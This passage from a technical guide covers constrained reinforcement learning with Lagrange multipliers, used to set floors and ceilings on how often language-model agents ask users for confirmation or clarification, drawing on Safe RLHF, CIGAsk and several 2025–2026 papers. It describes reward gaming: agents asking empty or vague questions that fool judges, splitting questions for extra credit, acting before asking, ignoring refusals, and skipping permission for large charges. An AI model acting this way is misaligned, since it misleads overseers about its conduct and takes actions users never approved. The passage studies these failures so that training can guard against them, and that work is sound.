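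Adding more floors can keep an agent from learning its main task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, their agent learned to satisfy all of them but failed completely at reaching the goal. They solved this by adding a floor on success, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent learned faster still when the multiplier for that floor also increased the weight on the main reward. An agent under several consultation floors could similarly learn to ask about everything without finishing its tasks, and a floor on task success might help it too.

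If the floor is 100%, the term a_t − 1 is never positive, so the dual update can raise the multiplier λ but never lower it. Even rare misses would keep raising it. When Roy and colleagues tested an impossible constraint, this growth wrecked training unless they normalised the multipliers. For actions that must never happen without permission, a software check that blocks the tool call is a better fit than a minimum rate.

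### Where the price rule is only approximate

The derivation assumes that the choice at one required point doesn't affect the others. In a real conversation, a customer may say yes to several charges at once, which reduces the burden of asking about each. The derivation also assumes that the agent can't change which required points it reaches, that it accurately learns how much it gains by skipping each one, and that it can tell the points apart. An agent that can't distinguish a large charge from a small one will spread its misses over both.

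The multiplier λ is in units of task reward only if the training code doesn't rescale the reward and the cost. Rajput and Vogelstein's code rescales the advantages for each to zero mean and unit variance before combining them, a step called advantage whitening. A λ of 0.4 in such a run therefore doesn't mean that a miss subtracts 0.4 from the task reward.

A charge for moving away from the starting policy softens the threshold. Adding λ to the earlier formula for a single repeated choice gives

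odds of asking = starting odds × exp((λ − g)/β)

With β at 0.01, a starting confirmation rate of 95% and a skipping gain of 0.02, the rate settles at 72% without a constraint, as before. Holding it at 90% requires a λ of only about 0.0125. This is less than the skipping gain because the starting policy already favours asking.

### A fixed bonus or an adjustable weight

A fixed λ amounts to an ordinary weighted reward, so a developer could leave out the dual update and give the agent a fixed bonus for asking. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, treats the coefficient in its reward as a fixed multiplier of this kind. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) also uses fixed penalties, and suggests training under set budgets as future work.

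The practical difference is in how the developer finds the right bonus. In the example of the five charges, a bonus of 0.35 produces a rate of 60% and a bonus of 0.45 produces 80%, but a developer who doesn't know the gains from skipping can't tell in advance which rate a bonus will produce. Rajput and Vogelstein give this as a reason for using a multiplier, since a fixed penalty has to be retuned for each budget. The multiplier saved them that tuning, but they still trained a separate policy for every budget they tested.

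To measure how hard the search can be, Roy and colleagues trained agents with fixed penalties for breaking one, two or three of the rules about the marker, the lava and the energy level. They tried every combination of penalty sizes, using seven sizes for each penalty that ranged from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

| Rules | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the rule, and many also did well at reaching the goal |
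| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both rules and did well at reaching the goal |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three rules and did well at reaching the goal |

In most of the 49 runs, the agent either broke a rule or did poorly at reaching the goal. The two good runs had quite different penalties, 0.10 and 2.0 in one and 0.25 and 1.0 in the other.

These results are evidence against fixed weights mainly when several rules conflict with the task. Looking at the marker barely interfered with reaching the goal, and any of the seven penalties was enough. A single minimum confirmation rate, where the gain from skipping is 0.02, may be closer to the marker case. The comparison with constrained training is also uneven, because each search run lasted 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. A search that focused on promising values would probably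 have needed fewer runs than a full grid.

Some methods vary the bonus but fix its coefficient. Su and colleagues give a bonus of α × (H − current rate) for using a visual operation, where H is the minimum rate, and no bonus once the rate reaches H. They note that α could adjust automatically but fix it for simplicity. The bonus shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common, so it doesn't encourage the model to go far beyond H.

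Applied to consultation, the bonus would leave the agent's rate below the floor, H. The bonus shrinks as the rate rises, and the rate stops rising when the bonus equals the gain from skipping, g, which happens at a rate of H − g/α. With H at 80% and α at 1, the agent would ask about the charge with a gain of 0.1 only 70% of the time, and about the charge with a gain of 0.4 only 40% of the time. It would never ask about the large charge, because the bonus can't exceed 0.8. This calculation assumes a separate rate for each kind of charge, as in Su and colleagues' floor for each question. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this shortfall because it keeps rising while the rate is below the floor.

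The best case for a fixed weight comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, who train language models to be helpful while limiting harmful responses. They replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over its limit:

J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

With this penalty, the developer only has to choose a large enough weight. In the example with an 80% floor, any penalty above 0.4 per excess miss gives a rate of 80%, because the agent is not penalized for its one permitted miss. A fixed bonus of 3 for every question would push the rate to 100%.

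Pandit and colleagues prove that if the reward never exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. A policy that exceeded it by more would have a negative total score, because the penalty would be larger than any reward it could earn. A policy that stays within the limit has no penalty, so it scores at least zero as long as its reward isn't negative. Task rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition.

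The bound is very conservative, though. Keeping excess misses below 0.01 per episode would require a λ of 100 when the maximum reward is 1. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ after trying several values, rather than setting it from the bound, and they acknowledge that the right choice depends on the task.

They also compared the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained two models with each method, one using the cost model from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses a multiplier, and one using their own cost model. A cost model is a learned scorer that estimates how badly a response violates the constraint. The table shows the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe.

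| Cost model | Lagrange multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The penalty did better with both cost models and more often produced responses that were both safe and helpful. But each combination had only one trained model, and Rajput and Vogelstein's results varied noticeably between runs with identical settings. In another test, Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed λ of 30 with an adjustable one that ranged from 3 to 10. The fixed λ made every response safe but suppressed many useful ones, while the adjustable λ left many responses to adversarial prompts unsafe. Part of this difference may come from the fixed λ being at least three times as large, rather than from its being fixed.

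For a consultation floor, a large fixed penalty could also make training erratic. The program estimates the rate from a batch, and near the floor, chance alone will put some batches just below it and others just above. The full penalty would switch on and off from batch to batch, whereas a multiplier changes by a small step each time. Like the Lagrangian, the fixed penalty also doesn't control which consultations the agent skips. Pandit and colleagues' limit applies to the average cost, so the agent could still skip the confirmation for every large charge.

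## Building the signal that detects a missed consultation

At each step of an episode, the constraint needs a label m_t, which marks whether consultation is required, and a label a_t, which records whether the agent asks. Ordinary training logs contain neither. The developer can write rules for actions that always need the user's approval, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and can train a model to recognise consultation points that take judgement to identify. Training will reward any message labelled as asking, so the labelling must also exclude messages that only look like consultations.

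### Rules for actions on a list

The developer lists the tools that always need approval. For the shop's agent, these might be the tools that file returns, charge cards and email customers. Whenever the agent calls a listed tool, the program marks a required point and checks the log for the customer's approval. The program can find all of these calls because every tool call has a name and arguments.

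Approval is harder to detect, because customers give it in ordinary language. One solution is to make the agent ask through a dedicated tool, as *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* does. If the agent must also pass that tool the exact action it proposes, the program can count an action as approved only when the customer has already accepted the same item, amount and payment method. When the customer refuses and the agent drops the action, the program should still record a point at which the agent asked. Otherwise the consultation rate would leave out the most useful confirmation requests, those that stopped an unwanted action.

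The log also records the order of events. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes an airline customer who wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600 but didn't say whether the limit applied to the upgrade alone or to the total cost. The agent made the upgrade first and asked about the budget afterwards. The outcome looked correct, but the customer had never given the confirmation that the airline's policy required. A rule requiring approval before the upgrade call would count this as a missed consultation.

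Rules work well when the policy requires approval in every case, but poorly when the need to ask depends on the conversation. For example, a customer might want to exchange her bottle for the same one in blue, which comes only in a larger size. A rule that exempts anything the customer requested would let the agent make the exchange without asking about the size, while a rule that requires a clarifying question before every exchange would bother customers who have already given every detail.

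Developers who build training tasks with missing information can often get the labels from how they built the tasks. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, had a language model remove details from exam questions or make them vague, and list what it had changed. Each list served as a checklist of what the tested model should ask about. In an audit of 50 of these questions, 45 of the lists passed a completeness check. Real conversations have no such list, and even in constructed tasks the agent may be able to look up a missing detail with a tool instead of asking. Someone has to judge those cases, and a cost model trained on their judgements can apply them across millions of steps.

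### The Safe RLHF cost model

Much of the later work on constrained language models starts from the cost model that Dai, Pan and colleagues developed in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and a scorer trained on those comparisons supplies the reward. Dai and colleagues trained one scorer for helpfulness and a separate one, the cost model, for harm.

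Crowdworkers first marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough answer to a question about how to become a serial killer would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Separating the two made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

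The cost model gives each response a number, C, which should be higher for more harmful responses. For each pair, let w be the response that workers ranked as more harmful and l the other. The pairwise loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Training lowers this loss by pushing C(w) above C(l). But the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The model could rank responses correctly and still not show which ones are harmful.

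The safety labels fix this. Let s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Dai and colleagues added two terms:

−log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l))

These terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Suppose w is harmful and l is harmless. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same pairwise loss as scores of 1 and −1, about 0.13. With the added terms, the total loss is 1.49 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, so training pushes the scores toward opposite sides of zero. Dai and colleagues interpret the terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary, where the cost is zero.

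The last step is the threshold. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Dai and colleagues therefore constrained the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter because the average cost must be further below zero. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as described earlier.

The researchers applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, collecting new labels and training new scorers each time. On their test prompts, the share of responses that workers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators rated the final model more helpful than the original. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the multiplier, because from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that elicited harmful answers and added them to the training data.

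Comparisons within the first round, judged by GPT-4, better isolate the effect of the design. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also replaced the cost model with an ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe responses, using its raw output as the cost. This reduced harm much less than the cost model did, which suggests that the rankings add information that the safety labels lack.

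### From harm to missed consultations

To adapt the labels, the developer would show annotators a conversation up to a given step and ask whether the agent should consult the user there, before revealing what the agent did. This label supplies m_t, including at points where the agent did ask. With a cost model that only recognised misses, the developer couldn't count all the points where consultation was required, and so couldn't calculate a rate. Hiding the agent's next step also prevents a good outcome from influencing the label. An annotator who had seen the correct refund arrive might decide that the confirmation was unnecessary.

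Annotators would then compare two possible next steps and say which was the worse failure to consult. They would rate progress on the task separately. Charging $400 without asking should get a higher cost than adding free gift wrap without asking, and the pairwise loss would train the model to rank them this way. The sign term s would be +1 for a missed consultation and −1 for any other step, such as a needed question or an action that needed no question.

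The threshold transfers less well, because an average of scores isn't a rate. Suppose the agent asks at 80 of 100 required points, with a cost of −3 each, and misses the other 20, with a cost of +4 each. The average cost is −1.6, which is below zero, even though the consultation rate is only 80% and the floor may be 90%. For the dual update, the developer should therefore convert the scores back into counts, treating a cost above zero at a required point as a miss.

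The scores can still set the size of the penalty for each miss. In the earlier example of five charges, an 80% floor left the most valuable charge unprotected because the agent gained 2.0 by skipping that question. Suppose the cost model scores a miss on that charge at 10 and a miss on each small charge at 1, and the training program multiplies λ by the score. The agent then asks about the large charge once λ passes 0.2. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.4, it asks about the large charge and three of the small ones, which meets the 80% floor and leaves only one small charge unprotected. This penalty no longer gives the exact Lagrangian for the floor, because it uses severity while the dual update uses counts. The method also depends on annotators rating the large charge as much more serious.

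A consultation cost model would probably be harder to train than the cost model Dai and colleagues built. They scored single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work, but whether an agent missed a consultation can depend on something the customer said ten messages earlier. Their model's accuracy on test responses also fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, so a developer will probably need to collect new labels as the agent's behaviour changes.

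Later work has mostly kept this cost model and changed how training uses it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) kept the same loss but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. For a given λ, Liu and colleagues scored each stored response as its reward minus λ times its cost, used these scores to relabel which response in each pair was better, and trained on the relabeled pairs. They then adjusted λ and repeated this. Their model averaged a reward of 4.26, compared with 0.39 for the first-round model from Dai and colleagues, though theirs also started from a newer base model.

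Its average cost was −0.58, just inside the limit of zero, but individual costs varied by about 17 on either side of the average. If the costs were spread evenly around the average, nearly half the responses were on the harmful side of zero. An agent could likewise meet an average limit on missed consultations while exceeding it in many individual cases. Pandit and colleagues, as described earlier, changed the penalty. Other variants, such as RePO and high-confidence versions of Safe RLHF, give a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average does.

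### Satisfying the signal without consulting

Once asking earns a reward, the agent can learn to produce whatever the signal counts as asking. The clearest example comes from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, whose training method, CIGAsk, rewards a model for asking when a question is ambiguous and separately scores how much the user's reply helps. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the second score, it asked about as often as the model trained with both, but its answers after asking were almost worthless. A consultation rate that only counted questions would have shown little difference between the two models.

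Empty questions take several forms. In CIGAsk's experiments, the most common were questions that the model immediately answered itself and restatements of the request in place of a question. Neither gave the simulated user anything to respond to. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a model that learned to ask vague questions, such as whether the user had anything else to add. The simulated user was so cooperative that it responded with the next part of its hidden instructions, so these questions earned high rewards in training, but they didn't work in more complex situations.

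An agent can also split one question into several. If each part counted as a separate required point, the agent would earn extra credit for splitting. The program can prevent this by giving credit once per required point, however many messages the agent uses. It must then match messages to points, which is a different task from counting the separate questions in a message.

Asking after acting is easy to detect for listed actions, as in the airline case. It is harder when the question seeks information, because the agent may have already committed itself without a tool call. For example, it might promise the customer a refund to her gift card and then ask which payment method she prefers.

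An agent can also ask at the right time and then ignore the answer. For example, the customer says no and the agent files the return anyway, or she names her credit card and the agent sends the refund to the other payment method on file. Comparing the tool call with what the customer accepted catches both errors. But training discourages them only if some simulated customers refuse or change their minds, because an agent that ignores the answer behaves the same as one that listens if every customer says yes.

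### How judging errors distort the rate

For questions in free text, a language model usually has to judge whether the agent really consulted the user, and its mistakes affect the measured rate. To illustrate, suppose the agent poses some question at every required point. A share r of these are real consultations and the rest are empty. The judge accepts 98% of the real ones and 20% of the empty ones, so the measured rate is

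0.98r + 0.20(1 − r)

If the measured rate is 90%, solving for r gives a true rate of 89.7%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. But if the agent has learned to phrase its empty questions so that 80% of them pass, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of only 55.6%.

| Share of empty questions the judge accepts | True rate when the measured rate is 90% | Change in the true rate for each point of error in the measured rate |
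|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 83.3% | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 55.6% | 5.6 points |

The last column matters because developers estimate the rate from samples. When the judge passes 80% of empty questions, a two-point error in the measured rate shifts the estimated true rate by about 11 points, so correcting for the judge's mistakes becomes unreliable.

The dual update makes this worse. While the measured rate is below the floor, λ rises, and the agent can respond by consulting more or by writing empty questions that the judge accepts more often. If an empty question loses less task reward than a real one, training favours the empty question. A developer who tested the judge only before training would still be using the 20% figure. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of the agent's questions during training, including some that the judge accepted.

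The judge can also miss real consultations, which limits how high the floor can be set. If it accepts only 98% of them, an agent that always consults has a measured rate of 98%. With a floor of 99%, λ would keep rising even though the agent already consults every time.

Zhao and colleagues had three language models judge the same 50 conversations. Each pair of judges agreed 96 to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60 to 80% of the time on which checklist items a question had covered. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them is wrong, so if a pair agrees only 60% of the time, at least one of the two must be wrong at least 20% of the time. Deciding whether a question counts as a consultation seems much more like judging the checklist items than judging the final answer.

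### Scoring what a question achieves

One remedy is to score the user's reply instead of the wording of the question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this with a small model that writes questions for a separate shopping or airline agent. The training program has a written description of what the simulated customer wants. It calculates the probability the model assigns to that description, first without the exchange and then with the question and reply added. The reward is the increase in log-probability, averaged over the words or word fragments in the description, and is zero if the model asks nothing.

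To stop vague questions from earning a reward, the researchers made the simulated customer reveal details only in response to specific questions. It answered "Anything else?" with a phrase such as "No, that's all."

With one agent, the question-writer trained on information gain raised average task success from 15.4% to 17.8%, while a version trained on a language model's ratings of question quality reached only 13.2%. The two did equally well on retail tasks, the setting in which both had trained, but the ratings-trained version did much worse on airline tasks. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a question-writer to 27.3% with the information-gain version. These gains are small in absolute terms. The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a 3-point gain on the airline tasks amounts to between one and two tasks. The consistent direction of the gains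 across the five agents is better evidence than any single comparison.

CIGAsk uses a similar score for questions about financial tables and other texts. It compares the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and keeps the agent's own question in both versions:

gain = log P(correct answer | question and reply) − log P(correct answer | question alone)

Keeping the question prevents the agent from getting credit for information it supplied itself, as when it writes both the question and the answer. CIGAsk also calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the scoring doesn't change as the agent learns.

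The agent learns when to ask from a second reward. On an ambiguous question, it gets +0.3 if it asks at least once and −0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear question, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the financial questions. The last column shows how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

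| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| No reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |
| Gain scored by the changing model | 23.3% | 9.8% | 0.359 |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the increase in asking, and information gain mainly makes the questions more useful. For a consultation floor, this suggests using λ to control whether the agent asks and a separate score to check whether the question was worth asking. Each row comes from a single training run, so smaller differences may be noise.

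The dual update works only if more weight on asking produces more asking, and another CIGAsk result suggests that it may not always do so. When the researchers raised the reward for when to ask from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of ambiguous questions on which the agent asked rose from 68.1% to 87.3%. At 0.5 it fell to 78.9%. The drop could be chance variation between runs. If it is real, an automatic multiplier could keep increasing the weight while the rate fell further below the floor.

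The simulated user also affects the result. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the user, CIGAsk worked almost as well as with GPT-4o. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulated user gave a reply consistent with its hidden intention only once. When good questions get nonsense replies, training gives the agent little incentive to keep asking them.

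Zhao and colleagues took a different approach and scored each question against the checklist of missing details. The reward for a turn before the last was

- −2.0 for giving a final answer too early
- −0.8 for a question that covered nothing on the list
- +0.8 for a question that covered some of the list
- +1.0 for a question that covered all of it.

On the last turn, a correct answer earned +1.0, a wrong answer −1.0 and another question −2.0. The −0.8 penalty directly discourages empty questions, but an agent could still increase its reward by splitting one question into several. If training sums the rewards across turns, two questions that each cover half the list earn 1.6, while one question that covers everything earns 1.0. The turn limit restricts how much splitting is possible.

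They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AskBench, the benchmark they built from these altered exam questions. Among conversations in which the model gave an answer, the share where it had obtained every missing detail rose from 21.4% before training to 67.9% after. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the trained model asked an unnecessary extra question in only 3% of conversations. The judge that supplied the training rewards also scored these results, but the trained model still scored higher when the researchers used a different judge. On another benchmark, the model answered every clearly specified request without asking anything before training, but only 62.5% of them afterwards. The penalty for answering too early may have made it ask even when nothing was missing.

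*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* scores an agent's questions by how much effort they require from the user. Its method, PPP, rewrites precise requests, such as software bug reports, to make them vague, while the simulated user keeps the precise version. A question takes low effort if that version contains the answer, medium effort if the user can't or won't answer, and high effort if answering would require further work, such as reading documentation. The agent earns 0.05 when all its questions take low effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

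On a task of finding the code responsible for a bug, the share of sessions in the low-effort category rose from 43.7% to 75.6% with the effort reward and fell to 37.8% without it. The agent trained with the reward learned to ask about every vague request but few precise ones, and it also performed slightly better on the task. The penalties would discourage an agent from meeting a consultation floor with irrelevant questions, but they don't measure whether it asked at a particular required point.

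### Permission needs its own label

Information gain undervalues confirmation questions. In one example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking which payment method to use scored +0.65. Asking whether she still wanted the exchange scored −0.05, slightly worse than asking nothing. The researchers treat that question as redundant because her answer only repeated what she had already said. But the shop's policy in Yao and colleagues' benchmark requires explicit confirmation before an exchange.

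The score measures how much the customer's answer raises the log-probability of her true goal. If the agent thinks two payment methods are equally likely, her choice can raise it by log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent is already 95% sure that she will say yes to the exchange, her yes can raise it by at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The better the agent predicts its users, the less information it gains by asking their permission. A yes still matters because it authorises the exchange, but the score has no term for authorisation. CIGAsk's gain has the same limitation, since it measures only progress towards the correct answer.

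A developer who used information gain to test whether a consultation was real would therefore label most confirmations as empty. The constraint would count them as misses, and the agent could not meet the floor at those points. Permission points need a rule that checks whether the customer accepted the exact action before the agent took it. Where the need for permission depends on judgement, a checklist like the one Zhao and colleagues used could include an item such as "the customer has approved the refund of $54.04 to her credit card". A judge would still have to decide whether the conversation met that item, and would sometimes be wrong.

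## Running the constrained training loop

Once the training program can label required consultation points and recognise the agent's questions, the developer can start the constrained run. PPO-Lagrangian repeatedly samples a batch of episodes, estimates advantages for the task reward and for the constraint, updates the multiplier, and then updates the policy. Rajput and Vogelstein describe these steps in detail for their ceiling on questions, and most of their loop would also work for a floor.

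### One iteration, step by step

The program copies the latest weights to a second model, which plays through a batch of episodes with a simulated user. Rajput and Vogelstein used 32 episodes per batch. In each one, the agent, a coding model, received a programming task with a flawed description, and at each turn it either asked a question or submitted code. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the complete description and instructions to answer only what the agent asked. An episode ended when the agent submitted code. If the agent hadn't submitted any after six turns, the episode ended with a score of zero.

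When the constraint is a floor on the consultation rate, a batch of 32 episodes gives a noisy estimate of that rate. If each episode has two required consultation points and the agent's true rate is 90%, the batch rate will usually fall between about 83% and 97%.

The program then estimates advantages with value heads, which are small networks attached to the language model. Each head predicts a future total from the conversation so far, one for task reward and another for cost. Separate heads make sense because λ changes after every batch, and each change would make a single head that predicted reward minus λ times cost out of date.

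At each step, the program compares what happened with what the head predicted:

δ_t = x_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here x_t is the reward or cost at step t, and the V terms are the head's predictions before and after the step. Generalised advantage estimation computes the advantage as δ_t plus a weighted sum of the later δs in the episode. In Rajput and Vogelstein's runs, the weights shrink by 5% per step.

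Suppose the shop's agent asks for confirmation 80% of the time and the floor is 90%. Under the earlier formula, m_t(ρ − a_t), the cost is −0.1 for asking and 0.9 for continuing without asking. Just before the choice, an accurate cost head therefore predicts 0.10, and an accurate reward head predicts 0.884. The combined advantage is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

| Choice | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined, λ = 0 | Combined, λ = 0.1 |
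|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | −0.004 | −0.2 | −0.004 | +0.016 |
| Go on | +0.016 | +0.8 | +0.016 | −0.064 |

Both combined values change sign when λ equals the skipping gain of 0.02.

The reward advantages in the table are averages. A single episode scores 0 or 1, so the program would need about 500 confirmed returns and 500 unconfirmed ones before the sampling error in their difference shrank to 0.02. Every miss counts the same toward the constraint, and the program can record it immediately, so the agent should learn from the constraint faster than it learns that skipping confirmation raises its average reward.

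Next, the program updates the multiplier. For a floor, the dual update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(ρ − q))

where q is the consultation rate in the batch and η is the step size. With a floor of 90%, a batch rate of 80% and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.01. For a ceiling of d questions per episode, where the batch averages n questions, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(n − d))

A ceiling's λ rises when the agent asks too much. To adapt ceiling code for a floor, a developer has to change the update so that λ rises when the agent asks too little, and change the cost from a question to a miss. If the developer changed only the update, λ would rise when the agent asked too little and penalise its questions, so the agent would ask even less and λ would rise further. If the developer changed only the cost, λ would fall to zero whenever the agent was below the floor, so the floor would have no effect.

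A batch with no required points has no consultation rate, so the program should leave λ unchanged. Rajput and Vogelstein used a step size of 0.1 and capped λ at 10. For each batch, they updated λ before the policy, so the policy update used the new λ.

Finally, PPO updates the policy. It goes through the batch up to four times, eight episodes at a time, and stops early if the policy has moved too far. A penalty also discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. The program rescales the combined advantages after the whitening described earlier, so λ changes the balance between reward and cost but not the size of the update. Rajput and Vogelstein ran the loop 80 times, for a total of 2,560 episodes, in about 11 hours on two GPUs.

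### A ceiling on a coding model's questions

Rajput and Vogelstein trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on HumanEvalComm, a set of short Python problems whose descriptions are ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete, or some combination of these. They used 303 problems for training, 52 for choosing between checkpoints and 417 for the final test. The reward was pass@1, which they define as the share of hidden tests that the submitted code passed.

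The cost was the number of separate (or "atomic") questions the agent asked, as counted by the simulated user. In one episode, the task was to check whether a list was sorted "in a specific order", and a sentence about duplicates in the task description broke off halfway. The trained agent asked about the order and the duplicates in one message, which counted as two atomic questions.

The counting rules count a request to describe the full behaviour of one thing as a single question, so the agent has a reason to ask broad questions. Sometimes a broad question can be the right one. When one description broke off before saying what the function should do, the trained agent asked what the task was. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, got no useful answer, and submitted the number 0.

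The untrained model asked 0.856 questions per episode and scored 0.690. Rajput and Vogelstein trained ten policies at seven budgets, with two runs each at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The table shows test results for budgets up to 1.0.

| Budget | Questions per episode | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | below the untrained model |
| 0.25 | 0.417 | below the untrained model |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
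| 0.75 | 0.719 and 0.782 | 0.748 and 0.761 |
| 1.0 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 0.778 and 0.764 |

At a budget of 0.75, the agents from the two runs scored 5.8 and 7.1 points higher than the untrained model and asked fewer questions. No other budget improved on both measures. At 0.5, the agents asked about half as many questions as the untrained model and scored about the same. Raising the budget from 1.0 to 1.5 or 2.0 gave no further gain.

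The agents didn't always stay within their budgets. One of the agents trained with a budget of 1.0 questions per episode averaged 1.072, significantly more than allowed. The agent trained with a budget of 0.25 met it on the 52 validation problems but averaged 0.417 on the test. It asked 13 questions in validation, and would have asked about 22 at the test rate. Rajput and Vogelstein also used those 52 problems to choose the checkpoint, which favours one that happens to ask few questions on them.

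At a budget of 0, no checkpoint met the limit, so the researchers kept the one that asked the fewest questions during validation. The cap on λ probably wasn't the cause, because λ would have reached only about 6.8 after 80 iterations if it started at zero and the agent kept asking at the untrained model's rate.

One of the runs at 0.75 also averaged slightly more than its budget, at 0.782. Rajput and Vogelstein count it as compliant because the excess isn't statistically significant. Under their test, an agent counts as within its budget unless there is significant evidence that it isn't, so with 417 problems an average of up to about 0.05 over the limit would pass. For a floor, the developer would want to count the agent as below it unless there is significant evidence that it is above.

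Two runs with the same budget could also differ considerably. At a budget of 0.5, their scores were 3.6 points apart, half the larger gain at 0.75. Rajput and Vogelstein think the small batches made both the policy updates and the multiplier less stable.

The multiplier added control over the number of questions, but it doesn't explain most of the improvement in scores. At budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, λ stayed at about zero, so these runs were close to ordinary PPO, and they still beat the untrained model. At a budget of 1.0, the average score rose from 73.7% to 81.1% in episodes with no questions and from 67.8% to 77.4% in episodes with one. The trained and untrained models asked about different problems, so these comparisons aren't exact, but the agent clearly got better at writing code as well as at asking. Some of the improvement was basic. In one example, the untrained model submitted the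 formula for a triangle's area without putting it in a function, and scored zero.

### How the loop trains the decision to ask

Each message from the coding agent began with a marker for either asking or answering. The model scored each marker, and during training the program picked one at random, favouring the higher score. The model then wrote the question or the code.

The policy update covered only the text after the marker, so it did not directly change how likely the agent was to ask. Rajput and Vogelstein explain that this likelihood changed anyway, because the same weights produce the marker's score and the text. When λ rose, the update made the wording of some questions less likely, which also shifted the markers' scores. They preferred this indirect method because a direct update would attribute the result of the whole episode to a single choice.

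The indirect route was enough to halve the number of questions. It may also have contributed to the failure at a budget of 0, but Rajput and Vogelstein didn't test a version that updated the marker directly.

Leaving the marker out of the update looks less reliable for a floor. If the update reinforces the wording of the shop agent's requests for confirmation, the agent could get better at phrasing them without making them more often. A developer using a floor should therefore include the marker in both the update and the penalty for drifting from the original model. In these runs the penalty also left the marker out, so it did not directly preserve the model's original rate of asking.

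Many agents have no marker, and they make the decision to ask as they write the first words of a message or choose a tool. An update that covers everything the agent writes, like the one Khebour and Krishnaswamy used for GRPO, trains that decision directly.

### What the experiment can't show about a floor

Every description in HumanEvalComm is flawed, and the simulated user can often supply what is missing. The answers raise the score, so the agents kept asking even when the limit was slack. When the limit was binding, the reward favoured more questions and the multiplier limited them. With a floor on confirmations, the reward would instead favour fewer questions and the multiplier would have to increase them. The runs at 0.5 show that a multiplier can change a language model's rate of asking substantially with little effect on its score, but not that it can raise the rate of a question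 the reward discourages.

The experiment also can't measure a consultation rate, because nobody marked the points where the agent needed to ask. When descriptions broke off early, the trained agents mostly skipped questions on the easier problems, while the untrained model skipped them more or less at random. This selectivity is useful when the number of questions is capped, but a developer still can't tell how many necessary questions the agents missed. None of the questions were requests for permission.

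A run with a floor would need different tasks. Some should require permission, with simulated users who sometimes refuse, and others should require no questions, so that the agent can learn when to go ahead. The floor doesn't limit needless questions, but the loop can handle more than one constraint. Rajput and Vogelstein used a second multiplier and a third value head for a limit of four turns per episode, though the limit never took effect because no batch averaged more than 3.33 turns. A developer could use the same arrangement to combine a floor at required points with a ceiling on questions elsewhere.

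### A limit on vouchers in customer service

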